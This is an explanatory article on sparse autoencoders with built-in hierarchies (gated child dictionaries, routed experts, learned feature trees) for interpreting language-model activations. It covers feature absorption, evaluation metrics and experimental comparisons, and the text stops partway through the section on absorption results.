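# Sparse autoencoders with a hierarchy built into the architecture: gated child dictionaries, routed experts and learned feature trees

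## What does it mean to build a hierarchy into a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of another network, usually a large language model, to break them into parts that a person can interpret. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary is usually an unordered set, so it may hold entries for "dog" and "corgi" with nothing in the network linking the two. Since 2024, several groups have built structure into the dictionary, by placing child entries beneath parent entries or by using a switch to choose among many small dictionaries.

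A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. Single numbers in that vector rarely mean anything by themselves. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents concepts as directions in the vector space and fits in far more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Only a few concepts are present at any one token, so an SAE has a chance of separating them.

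### Encoder, decoder and TopK

The structured designs mostly start from the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. For an activation vector $x$ of length $d$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each latent (a hidden unit of the SAE). Each row is a direction, and its dot product with the input (after subtracting a learned offset $b$) measures how strongly that direction is present. TopK keeps the $k$ largest of these values and sets the rest to zero. A latent with a value above zero is active, or "fires". The decoder multiplies each active latent's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by the latent's value and adds up the results to get the reconstruction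 $\hat{x}$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and the number of columns, called the width, is usually much larger than $d$.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. It uses no labels for concepts such as "dog", so researchers find out what a latent stands for afterwards, by looking at the text on which it fires.

The L0 of an SAE is the average number of latents active on one input. In a TopK SAE it equals $k$. Older SAEs pass the encoder's output through a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, and add a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ on the sum of the latent values. The penalty also shrinks every value towards zero, and the researcher has to tune $\lambda$ until the L0 reaches the desired value. BatchTopK, a common variant of TopK, keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so some inputs can have more active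 latents than others.

A latent that never fires gets no training signal from the reconstruction loss, so it can stay inactive permanently. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the reconstruction error left by the live ones. With both in place, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. Dead latents matter more in a dictionary with a hierarchy, because a child that may fire only alongside its parent has fewer chances to fire.

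### Why a flat dictionary mishandles general concepts

Suppose a text has 100 tokens that mention dogs, and 20 of those mention corgis. An SAE with one latent for "dog" and one for "corgi" could fire the first on all 100 tokens and the second on 20, for 120 activations in total. It could get an equally good reconstruction with only 100 activations if the "corgi" latent's decoder direction also included the dog direction, because the "dog" latent would then need to fire only on the 80 tokens that don't mention corgis.

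Any pressure towards few active latents therefore favours a "dog" latent that really means "dog, unless it is a corgi". Under TopK, where $k$ fixes the number of active latents, the saving takes the form of a free slot on every corgi token, which some other latent can use to reduce the error. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption, and they proved a general version of the count. Let $f_1$ be the parent concept's direction and $f_2$ the child's, both of unit length and at right angles. Give the parent latent the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child latent the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The expected sum of the two latent values is

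$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of the parent alone. It falls from $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ to $p_{11} + p_{10}$. Over the 100 dog tokens, that is the drop from 120 to 100. The proof measures sparsity by the sum of latent values, as the older ReLU SAEs do, and this sum falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so gradient descent has a slope to follow all the way to full absorption.

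The proof assumes that concepts always appear at the same strength and that the child never appears without the parent. Chanin and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in small simulations and got partial absorption. When the child occurred with the parent only 95% of the time, the parent latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 of its normal value.

Absorption also occurs in real models. In an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", where a separate latent for "short" fires instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. When they removed the S component from the "short" latent, its effect on the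 model's spelling answer disappeared. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Absorption is a special case of feature splitting, an effect observed earlier, in which several specific latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. In the dog example, complete splitting would leave latents for corgis, greyhounds and other breeds, but none for dogs in general. Splitting can be harmless, as in an SAE that Chanin and colleagues describe, which has one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Both are easy to find and to use together. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and looks correct on almost every example a researcher is likely to inspect. Someone who relied on such a latent to flag deceptive behaviour, for example, would miss some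 cases without knowing which.

### How researchers score an SAE

Four measures recur in the comparisons between designs. The simplest is variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 0 means that the SAE does no better than predicting the mean every time.

Loss recovered asks how well the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the field's standard test suite for SAEs, define it as

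$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal next-token prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction put in, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing an activation severely damages the model's predictions, so even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore be large in practice. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on this kind of measure, but the prediction loss with it in place matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

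Neither number is a good measure of whether the latents make sense. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by giving each possible input its own entry.

The first-letter test measures absorption directly, using the fact that a word's spelling implies its first letter just as "corgi" implies "dog". Chanin and colleagues first train a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the model's raw activations. They then find the SAE's main latents for that letter. If adding one more latent to a small classifier raises its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they treat that latent as part of a split and add it to the main group. They then take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive. For each of these tokens, they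 use ablation, which estimates the effect of switching latents off, to look for another latent that aligns with the probe and has clearly the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of tokens where they find such a latent, divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

This version misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbing, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the spelling information has already moved to another token. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation step and score each token by a ratio instead:

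$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

In this formula $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $p$ is the probe's direction, and the two groups are the absorbing latents and the main ones. A token scores 0 if the main latents account for the whole letter signal, and the final figure is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The two versions can give different values for the same SAE, so their rates should not be compared with each other. Both also test one narrow kind of hierarchy, letters over words, so a design could do well on them and still absorb "dog" into "corgi".

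Automated interpretability scoring uses a language model to judge how interpretable latents are. In SAEBench, the model reads text that activates a latent and writes a description of the latent. A judge then sees 14 new passages, 10 random and 4 from text that activates the latent, and predicts which ones will activate it using only the description. The score is the accuracy of those predictions, averaged over many latents.

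Noise in SAEBench's scores can hide differences between SAE designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the benchmark's evaluations five times on a single unchanged SAE. The interpretability score averaged 0.839 and varied enough between runs that two SAEs' scores must differ by about 0.016 for a single comparison to be meaningful. Chanin also trained four closely related SAEs from three random seeds each, and the differences in their interpretability scores could not be distinguished from noise. None of the quality measures in the audit separated SAEs as cleanly as plain reconstruction error. The audit left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific failure, so that score's noise level is still an open question.

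### A hierarchy from the loss alone

The best-known remedy for absorption leaves the network as it is and changes only the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the input without help from the rest, then a longer run of them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Matryoshka is the name for Russian nesting dolls; nested-prefix training is a plainer description. For a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths the loss is

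$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ the auxiliary loss against dead latents. Their main experiments use a dictionary of 65,536 latents and five prefixes, the shortest of 2,048.

A prefix of 2,048 latents has no room for every breed, so general latents such as "dog" reduce error the most there, and specific ones end up later in the order. Suppose a short prefix contains "dog" but not "corgi", and the two directions are perpendicular and of length one. If "dog" fires on a corgi token, the short prefix leaves only the corgi part unexplained, a squared error of 1. If "dog" stays silent, both parts go unexplained and the error is 2. Over 20 corgi tokens, silencing "dog" raises the short prefix's error from 20 to 40, so absorption now increases the training loss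 even though the full dictionary's error is zero either way. Once "dog" fires on corgis, a "corgi" latent that also carried the dog direction would add it twice, so training removes that direction from "corgi".

On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's version of the absorption test and measured a rate of 0.05 with nested-prefix training, against 0.49 for a comparable BatchTopK SAE. Variance explained fell only from 72% to 70%, which makes nested-prefix training the natural baseline for more elaborate designs.

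However, this protection works only if the general latent sits in a shorter prefix than the specific one. If "dog" and "corgi" land in the same block of the order, every prefix contains both or neither, and the old incentive returns. The general latents also pick up a little of the specific concepts. Because a fifth of the dog tokens are corgi tokens, the best single direction for all dog tokens leans slightly towards "corgi". Bussmann and colleagues' simulations with known concepts show small overlaps of this kind.

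More importantly for anyone who wants to read a hierarchy from the dictionary, the loss never specifies which latent is the parent of which. It orders latents from general to specific, so "dog" may come before "corgi", but "tax law" may also come before "corgi" without being its parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the dictionary as still a flat set. A researcher who wants parent–child pairs has to search for them after training, typically by checking which latents fire together.

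### Three places to put the structure

The alternative is to build the hierarchy into the network. The idea of arranging dictionary entries in a tree predates the SAE. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) traces it to tree-structured sparse coding by Jenatton and colleagues, who imposed the tree through a penalty on which entries could be active together. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues suggested that such methods might fix absorption. Recent designs use three devices to build in the hierarchy, sometimes in combination.

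One way to build in a hierarchy is to gate each child latent on its parent, so that the forward pass sets the child to zero whenever the parent is zero. The autoencoder then can't reduce the number of active latents by leaving "dog" off on a corgi token, because that would turn "corgi" off too and lose both parts of the reconstruction. Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE works this way, with one small child dictionary attached to each top-level latent. The gate also saves computation, because the network can skip every child dictionary whose parent is inactive. But it constrains only the pairs it connects, so a second "corgi" latent at the top level could still absorb "dog".

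The Switch SAE, from *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), holds many separate TopK dictionaries, called experts, and a router, which is a small network that gives each expert a probability for the current input. Only the most probable expert runs, to save computation. The router chooses an expert before the detailed latents are computed, but this is a thin hierarchy because no "dog" latent sits above the experts and contributes to the reconstruction. Because only one expert runs, there are two fair ways to compare such an SAE with an ordinary one. A width-matched comparison gives both the same total number of latents, so the routed SAE does far less arithmetic per input. A FLOP-matched comparison gives both the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) per input, so the routed SAE with $N$ experts gets $N$ times as many latents.

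The remaining method is to let training change which parent each child belongs to. In H-SAE, a child slot keeps the same parent throughout training, which determines only what the parent and child represent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) keeps the gate but stores each child's parent in a list that is revised at intervals during training. Luo and colleagues (2026) learn the links without a gate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes their design as several SAEs tied together by structural constraints and deliberate perturbations of the latents. Its published name is HSAE, so the name "feature-forest SAE" helps avoid confusion with H-SAE.

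H-SAE, Tree SAE and the feature-forest SAE all allow a child only one parent. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that many concepts need more than one. "Police dog" belongs under "police" as much as under "dog", but a tree can keep only one of the two links. Their design lets each latent have no parent, one or several.

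## How does a child dictionary that opens only when its parent fires work?

The rule that a child entry can be active only if its parent is active comes from signal processing. Researchers there applied it to wavelets, which describe a signal first at a coarse scale and then at finer ones. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010) cites work on it going back to Donoho in 1997. The rule is appealing partly because it saves bits when recording which entries are active. Larger dictionaries normally need more bits for this, but *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (2009) points out that under this rule the number of bits depends only on how many entries are active.

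Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, applied the rule to dictionaries learned from data. Their method has no encoder. For each input, an optimiser searches for a vector of coefficients $\alpha$, one per dictionary entry, that gives a low reconstruction error plus a low penalty

$$\Omega(\alpha) = \sum_{g} w_g\,\|\alpha_g\| .$$

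Each entry has a group $g$, made up of that entry and all its descendants in the tree. $\alpha_g$ holds the group's coefficients, $w_g$ is a weight, and the norm is either the Euclidean length or the largest absolute value. Take a tree with "dog" above "corgi", the largest-value norm and weights of 1. If both coefficients are 1, the groups {dog, corgi} and {corgi} each add 1 to the penalty, for a total of 2. If "dog" drops to 0, the total is still 2, because "corgi" keeps the largest value in {dog, corgi} at 1. An ordinary penalty on the sum of the values would have fallen from 2 to 1, and that reduction drives absorption.

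On small image patches, this tree penalty beat a flat dictionary of the same size at filling in missing pixels. The gain was largest when 90% of the pixels were missing, where the squared error fell from 0.721 to 0.659. On 1,714 machine-learning conference papers, the root of the tree collected function words and the branches collected subfields such as neuroscience and optimisation. But when Jenatton and colleagues used the topics to classify newsgroup posts, the tree and the flat dictionary did about equally well, so the tree's only advantage there was that it was easier to read. They also had to choose the tree's shape by hand.

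H-SAE, a sparse autoencoder, applies the rule more directly, as a gate in its forward pass. Each child is meant to represent only what remains of a specific concept after the parent's part is removed. In the older image dictionaries, by contrast, children often looked like sharper copies of their parent, according to *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011).

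### The geometry that H-SAE assumes

That idea comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Their theory is about the last step of a language model, which compares its final vector $\ell$ with a vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary and gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\ell \cdot g(y))$. Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens $y_1$ and $y_0$ by

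$$v \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

Suppose $v$ is meant to represent "animal". Adding it should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "parrot", or it would partly be a "dog" vector. The expression above must then be zero for any two animal words, so $v$ has the same dot product with all of them. In other words, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. Park and colleagues use this to give each concept's vector a definite length as well as a direction, and they prove that if one category contains another, then

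$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \perp (\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}).$$

The vector for "corgi" is thus the vector for "dog" plus a second vector at right angles to it, representing "corgi, given that it is a dog". The breeds together form a polytope, a solid shape with one corner per breed. Once the "dog" vector is subtracted, the corners lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Park and colleagues concluded from this that separate SAE latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would be hard to tell apart because they would point in similar directions, whereas latents for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would separate cleanly.

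They tested the theory on the small language model Gemma-2B, using 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. Each parent vector was nearly perpendicular to the matching child-minus-parent vector.

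Right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. One cause is that the words used to estimate "mammal" are a subset of those used for "animal". This overlap alone produces right angles, even when the vocabulary vectors are randomly shuffled. In reply, Park pointed to a control that removes the overlap by estimating each category from its own random 70% of the words. Only the real vectors stayed perpendicular. This answers the objection about overlapping word lists, although the right angles may be only approximate. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar coarse-to-fine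 geometry from how often words appear near one another, without requiring exactly perpendicular directions.

A bigger gap for H-SAE is that the theory covers only the model's output layer. It also requires whitening, a linear transformation that gives the vocabulary vectors equal variance in every direction. When Muchane and colleagues trained a small H-SAE on Gemma 2-2B's vocabulary vectors without whitening them, the latents had no coherent meaning. Yet their main models use activations from layer 20, an internal layer, and measure error with ordinary Euclidean distance. Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an important open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player. The theory is a good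 reason to try H-SAE's design, but it doesn't guarantee that layer 20 activations have the geometry the design assumes.

### The forward pass

H-SAE computes its reconstruction as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K(x)} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j D_j\, \mathrm{TopK}_1\big(\sigma(E_j P_j\, x)\big) \Big),$$

where $K(x)$ is the set of active parents and $\sigma$ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The computation has five steps.

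1. The top-level encoder scores every parent against the input $x$. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores $z_j$, and the network skips the child dictionaries of all other parents.
2. For each active parent $j$, the matrix $P_j$ compresses the input to $s$ numbers. Muchane and colleagues set $s$ to 4 when each parent has 16 children and to 8 when it has 64.
3. The child encoder $E_j$ scores parent $j$'s children from those $s$ numbers, and $\mathrm{TopK}_1$ keeps only the highest-scoring child.
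4. The child decoder $D_j$ turns the chosen child into a point in the small space, and $U_j$ maps that point back to the full space.
5. The network adds up the parents' contributions $z_j d_j$ and the children's contributions.

An input can have 64 active latents, made up of 32 parents with one child each. The largest models with 16 children per parent have about 16,000 parents, and so roughly 260,000 children in total.

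In the full space, a child's decoder direction is a column of the product $U_j D_j$, so the decoder directions of one parent's children all lie in the same $s$-dimensional subspace. This also reduces storage. For activations of length $d$, sixteen unrestricted children would need $32d$ numbers, because each has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. With $s = 4$, the matrices $P_j$ and $U_j$ need $8d$, and the two small matrices add very few.

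The children's subspace has fewer dimensions than the theory suggests it needs. Park and colleagues prove that the polytope of a natural category is a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, and a simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions. Here the 16 children share four dimensions, so they have to overlap. Because only one is active at a time, the overlap does little harm to the reconstruction, but it makes similar children harder for the encoder to tell apart. Muchane and colleagues also don't require $P_j$ and $U_j$ to be true projections, or the children's subspace to be perpendicular to the parent's direction, so any right angles have to be learned in training.

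Suppose, for example, that activations have three dimensions, with "dog" at $(1,0,0)$, "corgi" at $(0,1,0)$ and "greyhound" at $(0,0,1)$. The dictionary has one parent, "dog", with the two breeds as its children, and $s = 2$. The input is $(3,1,0)$, a strong dog signal with some corgi.

The parent's score is 3, so it is active and contributes $(3,0,0)$. $P$ drops the first coordinate, leaving $(1,0)$. The child encoder gives "corgi" a score of 1 and "greyhound" a score of 0, so $\mathrm{TopK}_1$ keeps "corgi". $U$ maps it back to $(0,1,0)$. The parent and child contributions add up to $(3,1,0)$, which equals the input.

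The input $(0,1,0)$ has the corgi part but no dog part. The parent's score is 0, so the child dictionary stays closed and the reconstruction is $(0,0,0)$, with a squared error of 1. A flat dictionary with the same three directions would reconstruct this input perfectly. H-SAE's design tolerates this error on the assumption that such inputs hardly ever occur, since an activation that encodes "corgi" should also encode "dog".

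In a real H-SAE, the parent also has to be among the 32 highest-scoring parents. On a token where many other concepts are strong, "dog" could have a positive score but rank 33rd, and then neither "dog" nor "corgi" would fire.

### What each loss term is for

Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x - \hat{x}^{\text{high}}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}},$$

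where $\hat{x}^{\text{high}}$ is the sum of the parents' contributions alone. The weights are $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$.

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. With this term alone, a parent could open its child dictionary and contribute nothing to the reconstruction itself. On the input $(3,1,0)$, for example, a child with the direction $(3,1,0)$ could reconstruct the whole input with zero error. The second term penalizes what the parent leaves unexplained. A proper "dog" parent leaves $(0,1,0)$ unexplained, so the penalty is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. A parent that contributes nothing leaves the whole input unexplained, so the penalty is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. Muchane and colleagues keep the weight low because the top level has less capacity than the full model and can't be expected to reconstruct everything.

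The second term also limits absorption that the gate allows. The gate checks only whether the parent is active, so "dog" could fire very weakly on corgis while "corgi" carries most of the dog direction. Suppose the input is $(1,1,0)$, the parent's value is $1 - \delta$, and the child has direction $(\delta, 1, 0)$ and value 1. The full reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ below 1, so the gate and the first term both allow almost complete absorption. But the parent alone leaves an error of $1 + \delta^2$, so the second term adds $0.1\,\delta^2$ to the loss compared with no absorption. Even if the sparsity term falls as the parent's value shrinks, it falls by only $0.001\,\delta$. The loss is then lowest at $\delta = 0.005$, which is practically no absorption. Competition among parents also discourages absorption, because a parent with a smaller value is more likely to drop out of the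 top 32, which turns off its child too.

H-SAE's protection against absorption therefore comes partly from its loss. The top-level term is a nested-prefix loss with two levels, the parents alone and then the full dictionary, but the parents-only level has a tenth of the weight. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, the gated design in which training assigns the parents, goes further by giving each level its own reconstruction term, all with equal weight.

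The orthogonality term applies only to the top level:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{\|ED - \mathrm{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2 - m}.$$

$E$ and $D$ are the top-level encoder and decoder, and $m$ is the number of parents. Entry $(i,j)$ of $ED$ is the dot product of parent $i$'s encoder direction with parent $j$'s decoder direction, so it measures how strongly parent $j$'s output would activate parent $i$. The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. If two parents both represented "dog", each one's output would activate the other, and the penalty would push them apart. If the typical overlap stays the same, the penalty as written shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, so a wider H-SAE may need a larger $\lambda_1$.

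Muchane and colleagues added this term to make the latents combine more cleanly, but they say they don't know whether it does. They keep it because, with it, well under 1% of latents fail to fire over a million tokens. The usual auxiliary loss against dead latents leaves about as few, so they can do without that loss.

The last term, a small L1 penalty, is less clear. The paper's text applies it to latents outside the top $k$, but its pseudocode sums the latents that remain active after TopK. Muchane and colleagues explain that very weak activations are often meaningless and that they want the model to rely on the most informative latents. This reason fits the pseudocode better. The pseudocode also omits the one-child rule that appears in the text and the main formula, so a reimplementation of H-SAE based on it would be a different model.

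Neither of the last two terms seems essential to the hierarchy. Muchane and colleagues removed each of them, and then both, from a small H-SAE trained on whitened vocabulary vectors, and saw no obvious difference in the latents for words such as "Queen" and "Chicago". They compared a few examples by eye, so they could have missed a modest effect. They don't report a run without the top-level reconstruction term, which the examples above suggest matters far more.

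### One child, an unscaled child and two levels

Muchane and colleagues allow one child per parent because they treat a parent as a category and its children as the possible values, as with breeds of dog. In the three-dimensional example, the input $(3,1,1)$ has equal corgi and greyhound parts, so it would lose one of them and have an error of 1. The limit is reasonable if the children are alternatives. One H-SAE learned a parent for question words with children for "what", "where" and "who", which fits the assumption well. Another learned a parent for airports whose children stand for US airports, the word "airport" and the size of an airport. All three can apply to the same token, in which case H-SAE has to drop two of them or leave them to other parents.

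*Digging Deeper* (2026) relaxes the rule. Its model, HiSAE, is based on H-SAE but keeps the $k_s$ highest-scoring children of each active parent. This suits attributes that occur together, but readers can no longer assume that a parent's children are alternatives to one another. HiSAE also trains on reconstruction error alone, without the separate top-level term that stops parents from turning into switches.

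In H-SAE's formula, the parent's value $z_j$ multiplies only the parent's direction $d_j$, and the child's strength depends on the input alone. An activation can therefore be strongly "dog" and only faintly "corgi", or the reverse. In the small models trained on vocabulary vectors, for the word "Queen", a parent for "king" had a value of 0.53 while its chosen child, for words like "crown", had a value of about −0.001. For "London", a parent for "English" had a value of 0.14 and its child for "British" had a higher one, 0.18. $\mathrm{TopK}_1$ selects a child even when none of them fits, but that child can contribute almost nothing, as in the "Queen" example.

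However, leaving the child unscaled makes the gate abrupt. With the input $(0.01, 1, 0)$, the parent is barely active but the child still restores the corgi part in full, while with $(0,1,0)$ that part disappears. Leaving the child unscaled also weakens the parent's training signal. Changing $z_j$ slightly moves the reconstruction only along $d_j$, so the parent's encoder learns from the parent's own contribution but gets no direct signal that opening the gate would have let a useful child through. Multiplying the child's output by $z_j$ would provide that signal, but every child's output would then scale with its parent's activation.

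Tree SAE has the same kind of on–off gate. Cao and colleagues report that it has more dead latents than other SAEs, which they attribute to its rigid structure. They suggest that a soft gate, which opens by degrees, might help.

H-SAE's two levels are fixed, as is the number of children per parent. If "animal", "dog" and "corgi" all matter, then "dog" has to be either a child of "animal", in which case it can't have "corgi" beneath it, or a parent in its own right, in which case no gate links it to "animal". In the second arrangement "dog" can absorb "animal" just as in a flat SAE. The geometry doesn't impose this limit. Park and colleagues prove that in a chain of nested categories, each step down is perpendicular to the step before it, so a third level would fit the theory as well as the second does. Tree SAE allows more levels by applying the gate repeatedly:

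$$f_i^*(x) = f_i(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{parent}(i)}^*(x) > 0\big],$$

where $f_i$ is latent $i$'s value before gating, $f_i^*$ its value afterwards, and the bracket equals 1 if the parent is active and 0 if not. Because the parent's own value has already passed through its gate, "corgi" can fire only if "dog" and "animal" both do. Each added level is one more gate that has to be open before a latent can fire and learn.

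The fixed number of children can also fit a concept poorly. Sixteen is more than a parent for question words needs and too few for a parent for cities, which could have thousands. Because each child dictionary belongs to a single parent, H-SAE has to learn a distinction such as "French" separately under "wine", "cheese" and "film".

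## What have experiments with gated child dictionaries found?

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAE on one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. About half came from English Wikipedia and the rest from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages. They used only the first 256 tokens of each English article. The data therefore has little conversation or code and nothing from late in a long document.

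The baseline is a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, also trained on the same data for four passes. It reconstructs about as well as the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, so it isn't a weak baseline.

### Does the hierarchy improve reconstruction?

Muchane and colleagues found that adding children improved both variance explained and loss recovered at a range of dictionary sizes, an effect they call dramatic. An H-SAE with 64 children per parent did about as well as a flat SAE that needed four times as much compute to run, although they didn't analyse compute in detail.

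With 32 parents and one child each, H-SAE can have 64 active latents, while the baseline can have only 32. SAEs reconstruct better when more latents can be active, so some of the improvement would probably appear without a hierarchy.

It isn't obvious how many active latents a flat SAE should have in a fair comparison with H-SAE. If H-SAE has 16,384 parents with 16 children each, recording which 32 parents are active takes $\log_2\binom{16384}{32} \approx 330$ bits. Identifying one child out of 16 adds 4 bits per parent, or 128 in all, for a total of about 458. A flat SAE of the same top-level width needs about 330 bits with 32 active latents and about 600 with 64, so H-SAE falls roughly halfway between them by this count. But H-SAE also has 64 numerical values to set, the same as a flat SAE with 64 active latents. A convincing comparison would therefore include flat SAEs at both settings.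 The 2025 paper includes only the one with 32 active latents, and Muchane, the first author, lists no later version on a personal project page.

Grandien and colleagues ran the missing matched comparison, but on image data. They gave every SAE 64 active latents and about 6,140 in total, and trained the SAEs on activations from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from Gemma-4 E2B, a small language model that also accepts images. They also tested nested-prefix training, which Muchane and colleagues did not compare with H-SAE. The table gives the share of variance that each SAE leaves unexplained, so lower is better.

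| Activations | H-SAE | TopK SAE | Nested-prefix SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.45% | 11.04% | 10.71% |
| DINOv2 | 26.47% | 20.29% | 22.17% |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 21.68% | 19.20% | 21.53% |

H-SAE does worse than the flat TopK SAE on all three, slightly on CLIP and clearly on DINOv2. But the Gemma-4 figure is doubtful. Grandien and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between each input and its reconstruction. In all their other results, the unexplained variance is close to one minus the square of that similarity. For H-SAE on Gemma-4 the similarity is 0.945, the highest of the six designs they tried, which would normally mean that about 11% of the variance is unexplained. One of the two numbers is probably wrong, or they computed it differently from the rest.

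The test may also have put H-SAE at a disadvantage. Matching the total number of latents left room for only 361 parents. With 32 of them active, the average parent fires on 9% of inputs, compared with 0.2% in Muchane and colleagues' largest models. Parents that fire so often can't represent anything very specific. H-SAE also trained in batches of 32,512 inputs for 100 passes over the CLIP and DINOv2 data, while the other SAEs used batches of 1,024 for 30 passes. H-SAE therefore received about a tenth as many weight updates and may not have finished learning.

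The original study shows that H-SAE reconstructs better when it is allowed twice as many active latents, but the only matched test shows no advantage. Training a flat SAE with 64 active latents on the same Wikipedia activations would take little compute and would largely settle whether the improvement comes from the hierarchy or the extra latents. Cao and colleagues did not include H-SAE among their baselines for Tree SAE, so their results don't address this question.

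### Absorption and translated sentences

Improving reconstruction can make latents less interpretable, so Muchane and colleagues also tested the latents themselves. They chose two narrower tests over automated interpretability scoring, which they consider misleading, particularly for abstract concepts.

On SAEBench's first-letter test, H-SAE showed less absorption than the flat SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew, as expected from its design. However, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption is worse in sparser SAEs, so H-SAE's extra active latents could account for part of the difference. A plain TopK SAE is also a weak baseline on this test, because nested-prefix training greatly reduces absorption.

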